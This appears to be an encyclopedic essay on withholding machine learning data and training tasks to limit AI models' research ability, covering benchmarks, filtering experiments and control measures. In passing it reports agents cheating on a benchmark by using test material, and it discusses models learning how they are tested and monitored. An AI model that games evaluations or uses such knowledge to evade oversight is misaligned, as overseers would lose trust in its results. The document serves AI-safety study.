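# Withholding machine learning research data and training tasks to limit AI research ability

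## How AI models learn to do machine learning research

Withholding machine learning research data and training tasks is a proposed way to limit how much AI models can contribute to building their successors. A language model gets its abilities from the text and tasks its developer trains it on. The reasoning is that if the developer leaves out machine learning papers, training code and machine learning exercises, the model should be worse at AI research but still useful for most other work.

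AI research ability is how well a model can do the work that produces better AI models: proposing ideas, writing and debugging training code, running experiments and interpreting the results. People single it out because a model that is good at AI research can help build a better model, which can then do better research. They also worry about scale. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research guesses that only dozens of top human researchers drive the biggest advances, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI researcher.

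### What each training stage contributes

Developers train a current model in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a large body of text, much of it from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability. This procedure is the same for every subject, but a model can predict the next line of a machine learning paper well only if its weights encode which methods exist, what settings researchers usually choose and what results they tend to get. Training scripts teach the model working habits, such as how to structure the program, which library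 calls to make and where to save progress.

AI models may carry habits from their pretraining data into their research. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to train smaller models by any method they chose. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of good answers. The researchers say this method is easy for AI models because it is so common on the internet, and therefore in pretraining data. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not compare these models with one that had never seen such text.

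Mid-training continues the same text prediction on a smaller corpus selected by the developer, typically with a lot of code, mathematics and science. A paper that was a tiny fraction of the pretraining corpus can be a much larger fraction of this one, so a developer who wanted a model to be good at AI research could include many research papers and well-maintained training code at this stage. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but continues text, and often fails to answer a question in the form the user asked for. All later training is called post-training.

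Reinforcement learning, the main part of post-training for present purposes, works on attempts instead of text. Its unit is the environment: a task together with an automatic score. A typical environment presents a software project with a bug and a set of tests. The model reads files, edits the code and runs it, and the score is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. In one common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the push on attempt *i* is

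A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the score of that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation run over all attempts at the same task. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets a push of +1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. If none succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce and the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the earlier stages left in place: the model has to succeed now and then before it can improve.

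This stage adds the skills needed to work through a long task, such as reading an error message, dropping an approach that fails, or checking a result before moving on. Ordinary coding tasks can teach all of these. Developers can also use machine learning work as the task, as *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) does. Persistence matters a good deal. Rank and colleagues found that many runs by the model Qwen3 Max ended within half an hour to three hours without a usable result, though the limit was ten hours. Among models running in the same software, longer runs tended to have higher scores.

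### One research task, step by step

One example of a small AI research job is raising the score of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researcher does this by training the base model further for at most ten hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The table shows what each step mostly needs. The division is a judgement, and some steps could go in either column.

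| Step | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|
| Check the machine, the time limit and the test script; get a starting score | General programming |
| Work out why the starting score is low: bad mathematics, or good answers in the wrong format | Machine learning knowledge |
| Find problems with worked solutions, and remove any that overlap with the test | General programming for the search and the matching; machine learning knowledge to judge which data will help |
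| Choose a method: imitation of worked solutions, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or one after the other | Machine learning knowledge |
| Write the training script | General programming, plus familiarity with machine learning libraries |
| Set the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data | Machine learning knowledge |
| Keep the run going through crashes and missing files | General programming |
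| Read the new score, decide whether the gain is real and what to change | Machine learning knowledge |
| Save the final model in the required form | General programming |

Rank and colleagues print a condensed log of one such job. Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on HumanEval, a test of completing short Python functions. Claude wrote a task list, measured Gemma's starting score, which was zero, and searched the web for a dataset of coding exercises. It then wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. It also wrote a filter to remove training examples that contained functions from the test.

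Opus 4.5's first training run covered 203,178 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. Anyone who trains models regularly would have estimated the running time first. The model then cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size, and the run finished. The evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing, which is an everyday debugging problem, and the model fetched the file. The score was 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%. By then the work had taken 104 turns over nine hours and twenty minutes and had cost $4.62 in Opus fees.

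How much machine learning knowledge such a job demands depends heavily on the target benchmark. The base version of Qwen3-4B scores 21% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, in the fixed chat format that PostTrainBench imposes, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), but Rank and colleagues measured 74.4% for the same model without that format. So when the Kimi K3 model, running in the Claude Code software, trained Qwen3-4B up to 76.4%, it probably taught the model little arithmetic and mostly got it to answer in the right form. Fixing the format can add much less on AIME, where the base model scores 9% even without the chat format. Kimi K3 raised that score to 18.9%, and the official post-trained version of Qwen3-4B reaches 26.7%, which is eight problems out of thirty.

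### Facts and skills

Some of the machine learning knowledge in the table is factual, such as knowing that LoRA exists, which datasets are good, and what learning rates are normal. The rest is skill, such as suspecting that a score of zero comes from a problem with the answer format, or sensing that a training run is too big to finish in the time left.

The distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do things came up early in discussions of removing abilities from models. RogerDearnaley drew it in a comment on scasper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. He thought filtering the training set was the best guarantee that a model wouldn't know the small share of facts that are dangerous, but he found it hard to see how a filter could remove a harmful skill and spare similar harmless ones. Thomas Kwa made a similar point about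 programming. He wrote that GPT-4's coding knowledge "doesn't reduce to a list of facts", though he thought removing it might still be possible.

A fact about AI research is usually in identifiable documents that a developer can find and delete, but a model with internet access can look it up again during a task, as Opus 4.5 did with its dataset. A skill is harder to look up, but it is also harder to trace to a source, because the model learns it from thousands of scripts, bug reports and scored attempts, few of which a reader would recognize as AI research. Another commenter on the same post, aog, raised this as the hard case for any removal method, in which a model assembles a dangerous ability from many individually harmless texts.

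### How researchers measure research ability

PostTrainBench turns the job described above into a standard test for agents. An agent is a model together with the software (the scaffold) that lets it run commands and keep track of a long session. In each job, the agent gets a base model, a target test, unrestricted internet access and ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, but no training data or starter code. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven tests gives 28 jobs. The tests range from mathematics and programming to creative writing and health advice. The rules forbid training on the test questions, altering the test script or substituting another model. A second AI model audits the code, and any run it flags receives only the untrained model's score.

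The overall score is a weighted average. Each test *i* gets a weight in proportion to

w_i = 1 / (s_i^instruct − s_i^base)

where s^instruct is the average score of the official post-trained versions of the four models and s^base that of the untrained ones. On AIME the gap is 27.5 points (29.2 against 1.7). On BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, it is 83.5 points. A point gained on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

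Scores on *PostTrainBench* have risen fast. In March 2026, Rank and colleagues reported 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in September 2025), 17.1% for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 23.2% for Opus 4.6. The later conference version of the paper gives 27.9% for the best agent. In August, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 468* that Opus 5 scored 34.1% and Fable 5 41.8%, and that the start-up Intology had raised Opus 5's score to 44.7% with its research software, Locus. The official post-trained models average 51.1%, and Clark expected an agent to pass that figure before the end of 2026. Newer results in *TrainExplorer*, from November, are for single base models, so they are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% on Qwen3-4B, whose official post-trained version scored 44.8%.

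The 51.1% score is often called the human baseline, which is a little misleading because no human did the ten-hour task. It is the score of models that companies post-trained for general use, with thousands of GPU hours. An agent instead trains a model for one test at a time, which is how GPT-5.1 Codex Max could bring Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL when Google's own version gets 67%. An agent that passed 51.1% would be very good at focused improvement but might still be unable to produce a good general-purpose model. Intology reported 51.6%, on an extended variant of the benchmark and with more than 4,000 GPU hours, but it compared that result with the official release of only one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

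Low scores also need careful interpretation, because base models score 7.5% before any training by the agents, and 18.1% if the prompt contains a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily, just by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought much higher scores would probably require reinforcement learning, distillation (training on the output of a stronger model) or new methods. If they were right, the rise from 23% to 42% during 2026 is more informative than the earlier rise, because it went past 30%.

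A score also depends on the scaffold, which is the software the model runs in. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one. Testing whether withholding had worked would therefore require trying the model in several scaffolds, since poor software could be mistaken for missing ability. Cheating can also inflate scores when the audit misses it. The auditing model flagged Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of its 84 runs.

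PostTrainBench covers the part of the work where progress can be measured with a number. Other benchmarks test related skills. Import AI (2026) treats SWE-bench as a proxy for general coding competence, and Claude Mythos Preview scores 93.9% on it, close to its ceiling. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine learning competitions from Kaggle, and RE-Bench consists of open-ended research engineering problems that human experts have also attempted.

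Agents do much worse when they have to supply the idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This resembles a small natural experiment in withholding, because the models lacked one discovery and did not make it themselves, but a single technique is weak evidence. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) reports a similar shortfall. Five models were given 12 hours and H100 GPUs for each of 25 autonomous research challenges, and all five fell below the target.

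For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the central questions of unpublished conference submissions and had the original authors review the resulting papers. According to R&D World, the reviewers graded the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, and complained of weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions. These results match the views of AI researchers in Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), who judged engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

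No benchmark covers all of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, including monitoring large training runs and maintaining computing clusters, and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it alone). Epoch AI stresses that the ratings are subjective, but such a list shows which parts of the work are not tested by a benchmark on which scores are rising.

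Even a few parts of research that AI can't speed up can limit how much faster the whole goes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of the Kirgis study, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). A hundredfold speedup of half the work makes the whole only about twice as fast, and the same speedup of nine tenths of the work makes it about nine times as fast. A developer could therefore slow AI research down by making a model bad at only part of it, provided that neither people nor other models could quickly do that part instead.

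## What would be withheld, and the argument for withholding it

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made an early version of the proposal in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), an essay on his blog and LessWrong. He wanted developers to delete two kinds of text before pretraining, forums that discuss AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and the machine learning papers on arXiv, where researchers in the field post most of their work. His first motive was to keep models from learning how they work and how people test them. He didn't discuss the speed of AI research, but a developer who wanted to slow it down would start by removing many of the same papers.

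In a comment on the LessWrong version, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, one reader objected that filtering out entire sites was too broad to do much good, and suggested having GPT-4 search the data for a few narrow topics. Millidge agreed that developers could be more selective, and called his own method "the broadest and crudest thing that will work". He still preferred to delete too much, since some documents would always slip through. He thought a single company could do this alone, but that an agreement among all of them would be better.

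### The claim about cost, and four objections

The proposal is attractive only if it does little harm to a model's general capabilities. A model that knows nothing is safe but useless, so developers have to trade some usefulness for safety. Millidge thought they could gain a lot of safety at "almost no general capability cost", mainly because the alignment forums are a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in pretraining corpora.

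Millidge considered four objections. The first was that many plans for solving alignment rely on AI models to help with the research, and a model that has never read any alignment research will be a poor assistant. He proposed training the model without this text, testing whether it is safe, and only then fine-tuning a specialist on alignment research under close monitoring. Even the specialist would not see the most sensitive material, such as the exact test protocols. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly suggests a separate variant for alignment research with stricter safety measures. Training a separate specialist is a reasonable answer if the worry is deception. It works less well as part of an effort to slow AI research, because much alignment work consists of training models and running experiments on them, and a specialist that can do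 this can probably do other machine learning research too.

Another objection was that deleting machine learning papers might make the model worse at everything. Training on code seems to help general reasoning, and these papers might too. Millidge said he would be surprised if deleting them did such harm, though he was less confident about the papers than about the forums, and he would accept a loss if there was one. The papers' small share of the corpus is weak evidence that deleting them would have a small effect, because developers can give selected papers far more weight in mid-training.

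He had the least sympathy for the complaint that high-quality text is running out and developers need all of it. He pointed out that developers already discard good text, such as copyrighted or sexual material, for legal reasons.

The last objection was that a filter will miss things, and a very intelligent model could infer what it removes. Millidge granted that this might be true but thought filtering would very likely still have a significant impact. He guessed that removing the two alignment forums and the machine learning papers would take out about 80% of the offending material. That guess doesn't apply to AI research ability, which models also learn from code repositories, library documentation, tutorials and bug reports. He also didn't consider reinforcement learning tasks, so his proposal covers only part of what a developer would have to withhold today.

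### Three different aims

People who want a model to know less about machine learning may be trying to slow research inside the company that trains it, to deny help to outside users, or to keep the model from learning about itself. These aims call for different measures.

The case for slowing research inside the developer is that automated research may feed on itself. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, offers a simple model of this. If *C* is the research ability of AI systems, and they improve it at a rate proportional to its current level, then

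dC/dt = kC, and so C(t) = C₀e^(kt)

where *k* is a constant and C₀ is the starting level. Growth is exponential, provided that slow experiments, scarce hardware and harder-to-find ideas don't get in the way. Lermen also expects automation to speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, because capabilities are easier to score. He cites a set of interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. In July 2026, the think tank IFP reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination.

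Under Lermen's equation, a single cut would achieve little. If a developer halved *C* once and growth then continued at the same rate, the delay would be ln 2 / k, or one doubling time. If the developer instead held every new generation at some fixed level C*, AI systems would contribute at the constant rate kC* rather than an accelerating one. For this aim, the limit has to apply to every generation and to every model the developer's own staff can use, because a secret unfiltered copy would defeat it.

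Denying help to outsiders is much easier. The developer can keep a fully capable model for itself and restrict what customers get. Anthropic does this with classifiers that detect requests about frontier model development, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. A developer could also serve different versions to different customers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that chosen abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer can switch off for users it trusts less.

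Restricting outsiders does not slow the leading company, however. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made this point in a thread that Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Howard argued that a company that wants to slow self-improvement should stop using its own top-ranked model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he is right that restricting outsiders and slowing self-improvement are different aims. A measure that serves one can work against the other by widening the leader's advantage.

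Keeping a model ignorant of itself requires deleting the least machine learning text. Developers would remove descriptions of how models like it are built, monitored and tested, but could keep most ordinary training code. A related worry is that a model trained on many predictions of misaligned AI will come to behave as they describe. Deletion may not be the best remedy, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that most of the improvement in behavior came from adding positive text about AI, and that also filtering out AI-related text brought only marginal gains. The experiments measured behavior, so they don't show whether a filtered model would know less about its tests or be worse at research.

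### Data, learning and system measures

Withholding is one of several ways to limit what a model can do. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts these by where the developer intervenes. Data measures change what the model trains on, by filtering a corpus, carefully selecting a small one, or generating synthetic text. They apply to every stage of training, so they include leaving machine learning tasks out of reinforcement learning.

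Learning measures change a model's weights or internal activity, usually after pretraining. They include unlearning and training the model to refuse. Manheim argues for refusal in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*. System measures put controls around the model without changing it, such as classifiers on its inputs and outputs, monitors that read its reasoning, and rules on which tools it may use with which information.

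Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing an ability from removing it. A model that refuses to write a training script may still know how to write one, and further training or a carefully worded prompt can bring the ability back. Filtering is meant to remove the ability, but the developer has to find nearly all the relevant data, whereas learning measures can often work from an incomplete set of examples. If the ability survives filtering, the only remedy within this layer is to retrain on a better-filtered corpus.

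Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for models with public weights, because users can remove the other safeguards. A developer's own staff are in much the same position, since they hold the weights and run the system around them. Controlling the training data is therefore the natural choice for slowing research inside the company.

Siddiqui and colleagues address the objection that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to remove without damaging general reasoning. They reply that imperfect removal still makes the ability harder to recover, which stops most attackers because most have limited resources. This is a good reply for outsiders, but a much weaker one for a frontier developer, which has the weights, the original data and enormous computing power.

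### The argument as premises

The argument for capping AI research ability by withholding has six premises.

1. **The ability can be identified.** Developers can say what counts as AI research and measure how well a model does it. A model that failed every research benchmark but still sped up a real research team would refute this.

2. **It depends on identifiable data and tasks.** Someone can pick out the text and environments that teach it. The premise is false if models learn most of it from ordinary code, mathematics and science, in pieces too small and scattered for anyone to label.

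3. **Removing these data and tasks suppresses the ability.** The direct test is to train two models of the same size with the same computing power, one with the material and one without. If they do research about equally well, the premise fails.

4. **General ability survives.** The filtered model should code and reason about as well as one that lost the same amount of randomly chosen text. A clear deficit on tasks unrelated to machine learning would count against the premise.

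5. **The model does not regain the ability.** It would fail if a short round of fine-tuning, a folder of papers in the prompt, web access or the model's own reasoning restored most of what was missing at low cost.

6. **Enough developers comply.** One capable developer that kept training unrestricted research models could be enough to refute this, at least if others could buy or copy the results.

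The closest evidence for the third premise comes from medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from pretraining and report that, at the largest scale they tested, a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much training compute to match an unfiltered one in that subject. However, medicine has its own vocabulary and journals, while a training script looks much like any other Python program. The result shows that filtering can work very well on a subject with fairly clear boundaries, but it is weaker evidence that filtering would work on a subject without them.

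Other sources identify the same weaknesses. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that filtering shows promise, and may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as offensive text. AI research is complex, so this is mildly encouraging. But the update also warns that developers can't easily be sure they have removed all the targeted material from large datasets. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two unsolved problems: whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, and whether filtering one subject damages another. These bear on premises 3 and 4. On premise 5, Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a large model may rebuild missing knowledge by combining the basic concepts it still has.

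The sixth premise is about politics and money. The forum post *on excluding dangerous information from training* predicts that such exclusions will spread from cautious companies to less cautious ones because they are simple and cost relatively little. Excluding AI research data is less likely to spread this way, because companies have much stronger reasons to want a model that is good at AI research. Some proposals would use a treaty instead. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), treaty members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside a joint project.

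A full slowdown requires all six premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument only a 26% chance. This somewhat understates the argument's strength, because most of the premises can be partly true and a partial cap would still cause some delay. The other aims require fewer premises. A company that only wants to deny help to its customers doesn't need the sixth premise if its rivals' models are clearly worse, and a company can keep information about a model's tests out of its training data whatever other companies do.

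### Where the boundary would run

Before filtering anything, a developer has to decide what counts as machine learning material. A narrow rule could use the same scope as Anthropic's classifiers, which cover frontier language model development, including pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine learning chips. Those classifiers act on users' requests, but a developer could apply the same definition to documents and tasks. A broad rule, similar to Millidge's, would withhold anything mainly about building, training or running machine learning models in any field. The table shows our judgement of how both rules would apply to seven hard cases.

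| Text or task | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| A linear algebra textbook | Keep | Keep |
| The documentation of PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks | Keep, except pages on training across many machines | Withhold |
| A winning solution to a data-science competition | Keep | Withhold |
| A GPU kernel (a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor) | Withhold if it speeds up frontier language models | Withhold if it serves any neural network |
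| A paper on predicting protein folding with a neural network | Keep | Withhold, or at least the parts about the network |
| Code that schedules jobs on a computing cluster | Withhold if it manages large language model training | Withhold if it manages machine learning jobs of any kind |
| A task to fix a bug in a training library | Withhold if the library is for large-scale pretraining | Withhold |

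The textbook stays in the training data under both rules because engineers, statisticians and graphics programmers need linear algebra. Even a broadly filtered model would therefore know the mathematics behind neural networks, and could use it to work out some of what the developer had deleted.

The competition solution might predict house prices with decision trees, which has very little to do with language models. But it also teaches habits that any researcher needs, such as setting aside data for a final check and distrusting a lucky score. MLE-bench uses such competitions, so a developer who kept the solutions in the training data could see the model score highly on it and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that withholding had failed.

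Filtering GPU kernels by subject would separate texts that teach the same skill. A kernel for a weather simulation and one for a language model both require the programmer to split up the work and move data through memory efficiently. Deleting only the language-model kernels would remove some specific tricks but leave most of the skill. Many kernels, such as fast matrix multiplication, can't be sorted by subject, since they are useful for both purposes. Scheduling code raises the same problem because universities and weather centres run general schedulers that would work just as well for an AI company.

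How much of the protein paper is withheld would depend on whether the developer filters whole papers or smaller pieces of text. If the developer filters by arXiv's subject labels, whether the paper is withheld may depend on whether its authors filed it under biology or machine learning. A filter that works on single passages or tokens, like Rathi and Radford's, could in principle keep the biology and remove the description of the network, but a reader would then learn what the method found without learning how.

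A developer can tell little from the library's name about what a model would learn by fixing the bug. If the program crashes because of a wrong file path, the model learns ordinary debugging. If the program runs without crashing but averages the training error incorrectly, the model has to know what the number should look like, which is much closer to research skill. The developer would therefore have to label each task separately, and reinforcement learning may use very many tasks.

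The narrow rule is cheaper and would annoy fewer users, but it leaves much of a model's AI research ability in place. For example, the tasks in PostTrainBench don't involve pretraining pipelines, distributed training or chip design, so a model trained under the narrow rule could probably still do them well. A developer who chose that rule would need a different benchmark to test whether it had worked.

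## Filtering machine learning papers and code out of pretraining

After deciding what counts as machine learning text, a developer has to find it among trillions of tokens and train a model on the rest. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that did this. The best-documented filters target biology, medicine and weapons, which mostly have distinctive vocabularies.

### How to build a filter

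*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of a filter, one meant to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. The researchers defined that knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about virology, genetic engineering and similar subjects, so they didn't have to decide for themselves what to include. The test's questions are harmless, but a model that can answer them can probably also provide more dangerous information.

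O'Brien and colleagues next needed labelled examples to train the filter. The WMDP-Bio team had already collected 24,453 papers that contain the target knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. A filter trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They also had a larger model label about 75,000 web documents.

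The first screen was a blocklist of suspicious terms. A language model extracted technical terms from the target papers, and the researchers kept the 6,178 that were common there and much rarer in general biology. Any document with at least two of these terms counted as a hit. Searching for fixed strings takes so little compute that a developer can run it over a whole corpus. In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents (its recall), but only 44% to 58% of its hits were correct (its precision).

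The second screen was a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It processed only the first screen's hits, about 8% of the pretraining documents, and estimated the probability that each contained target knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues set the deletion threshold at 0.0105, so they deleted any document with an estimated probability above about 1%. This removed about 5% of the mid-training documents, whereas a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%. Building and running both screens added less than 1% to the computing power used for training.

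The last steps are to retrain the model on the filtered data and measure the effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on the full corpus and the others on filtered versions. Each model had the same design and was trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences between them should come from the data.

### What the filtered models lost

The setup that best preserved general knowledge used the blocklist alone in pretraining and both screens in mid-training. On a version of WMDP-Bio without the questions that models can guess from the answer options, the score fell from 43.0% to 34.0%. Random guessing gives 25%. In a harder format, where the model can't compare the options, the score fell from 36.3% to 26.8%, which is close to chance. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.8%.

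This was despite many mistaken deletions, including an article about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting C# software from reverse engineering. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the study from EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, the researchers say they now think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter aggressively, but none of their general tests asked a model to write code, the ability a machine learning filter would be most likely to damage.

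*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, with a broader target of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team compared six classifiers, from a simple list of dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, and rated most of them by F1, a combination of precision and recall that is 1 for a perfect classifier. Sonnet scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

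The filter reduced the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. This sounds like very little, but the questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing would still get about 25%. Only the part above 25% reflects knowledge, and the share that survived filtering is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

By this measure, the model therefore lost about a third of what it had known. The estimate is rough because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the loss could be roughly 28% to 39%. The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice result gives a loss of one half. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics or prose, or in how well the model predicted code.

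Chen and colleagues also tried adding Sonnet, the classifier with the best F1, as a second check on the smaller one. This failed, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. A developer has to train a model to find out whether a filter works, because the classifier's test score isn't enough to tell.

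### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter either keeps or removes a whole text. If a long biology article contains two sentences of medical advice, the filter must delete the entire article or leave the advice in. Leaving it in can matter because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

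Their own filter classifies each token separately. One version, called loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other, called removal, also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text readable, but may let the model learn something about medicine from context.

Labelling single tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They found 600 features in Google's Gemma 2 9B that respond to medical content, labelled tokens by whether these features were active, and trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text. They then varied how much they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For any given loss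 of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

The 7,000-fold figure from this study is a compute slowdown, which is the ratio

S = C_f / C_u

where C_f is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and C_u is the amount with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, S was about 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. If a developer's training compute grew fourfold each year, a factor of 7,000 would correspond to a little over six years of growth, and a factor of 30 to about two and a half.

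The 7,000-fold slowdown deserves some caution because it probably depends on extending the trend to models smaller than any that were trained. Under the usual rule for matching data to model size, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so the largest model would have used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million weights. But this extrapolation is unlikely to explain the huge difference between token and document filtering.

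The token-filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and equally well in other sciences and the humanities. Their written answers to health questions were usually wrong, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also lists this as an open question. Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the labels at random and found that even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text could make up for a poor classifier, but it also removed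 more harmless text and made the models worse at everything else.

### How long the effect lasts

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the target papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens to see how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge. The models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject, failed much sooner. However, filtering did not stop the models from using facts supplied in the prompt. Rathi and Radford found that undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing an unlearning method, whereas undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

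These results show that filtering is harder to undo than the alternatives, but undoing it can still be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Machine learning would not have this obstacle, because the papers and code are mostly public and the developer's own filter would already have separated them from other data.

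Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment shows durability more clearly, because they trained the filtered models until the ability came back. They used protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences much as a text model learns to predict words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. As in the medical study, the larger models lost more.

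Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. It took at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining. The compute required rose with model size, from 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations) for a model with 150 million weights to 14–24 exaFLOPs for one with 3 billion. Fine-tuning the larger model took only $47 to $79 of GPU time. Even if the cost kept rising with size, it would hardly deter a company that had just paid for pretraining.

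Maiwald and colleagues restored some of the ability without using any viral data. They fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training still performed better. Further training on ordinary programming and mathematics might likewise restore some AI research ability, even without the deleted text. Proteins are very different from code, so this result is only a reason to test for the effect.

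*DETER* (2026) describes a way to make a model harder to retrain by using the text that filtering would remove during pretraining, with ordinary filtering as the baseline.

### A worked example with 15 trillion tokens

A filter for a frontier model would have to process a much larger corpus than any of these. Suppose the corpus has 15 trillion tokens and 0.5% of them, or 75 billion, are machine learning text. A filter that catches 95% of this text would leave 3.75 billion tokens of it in the corpus.

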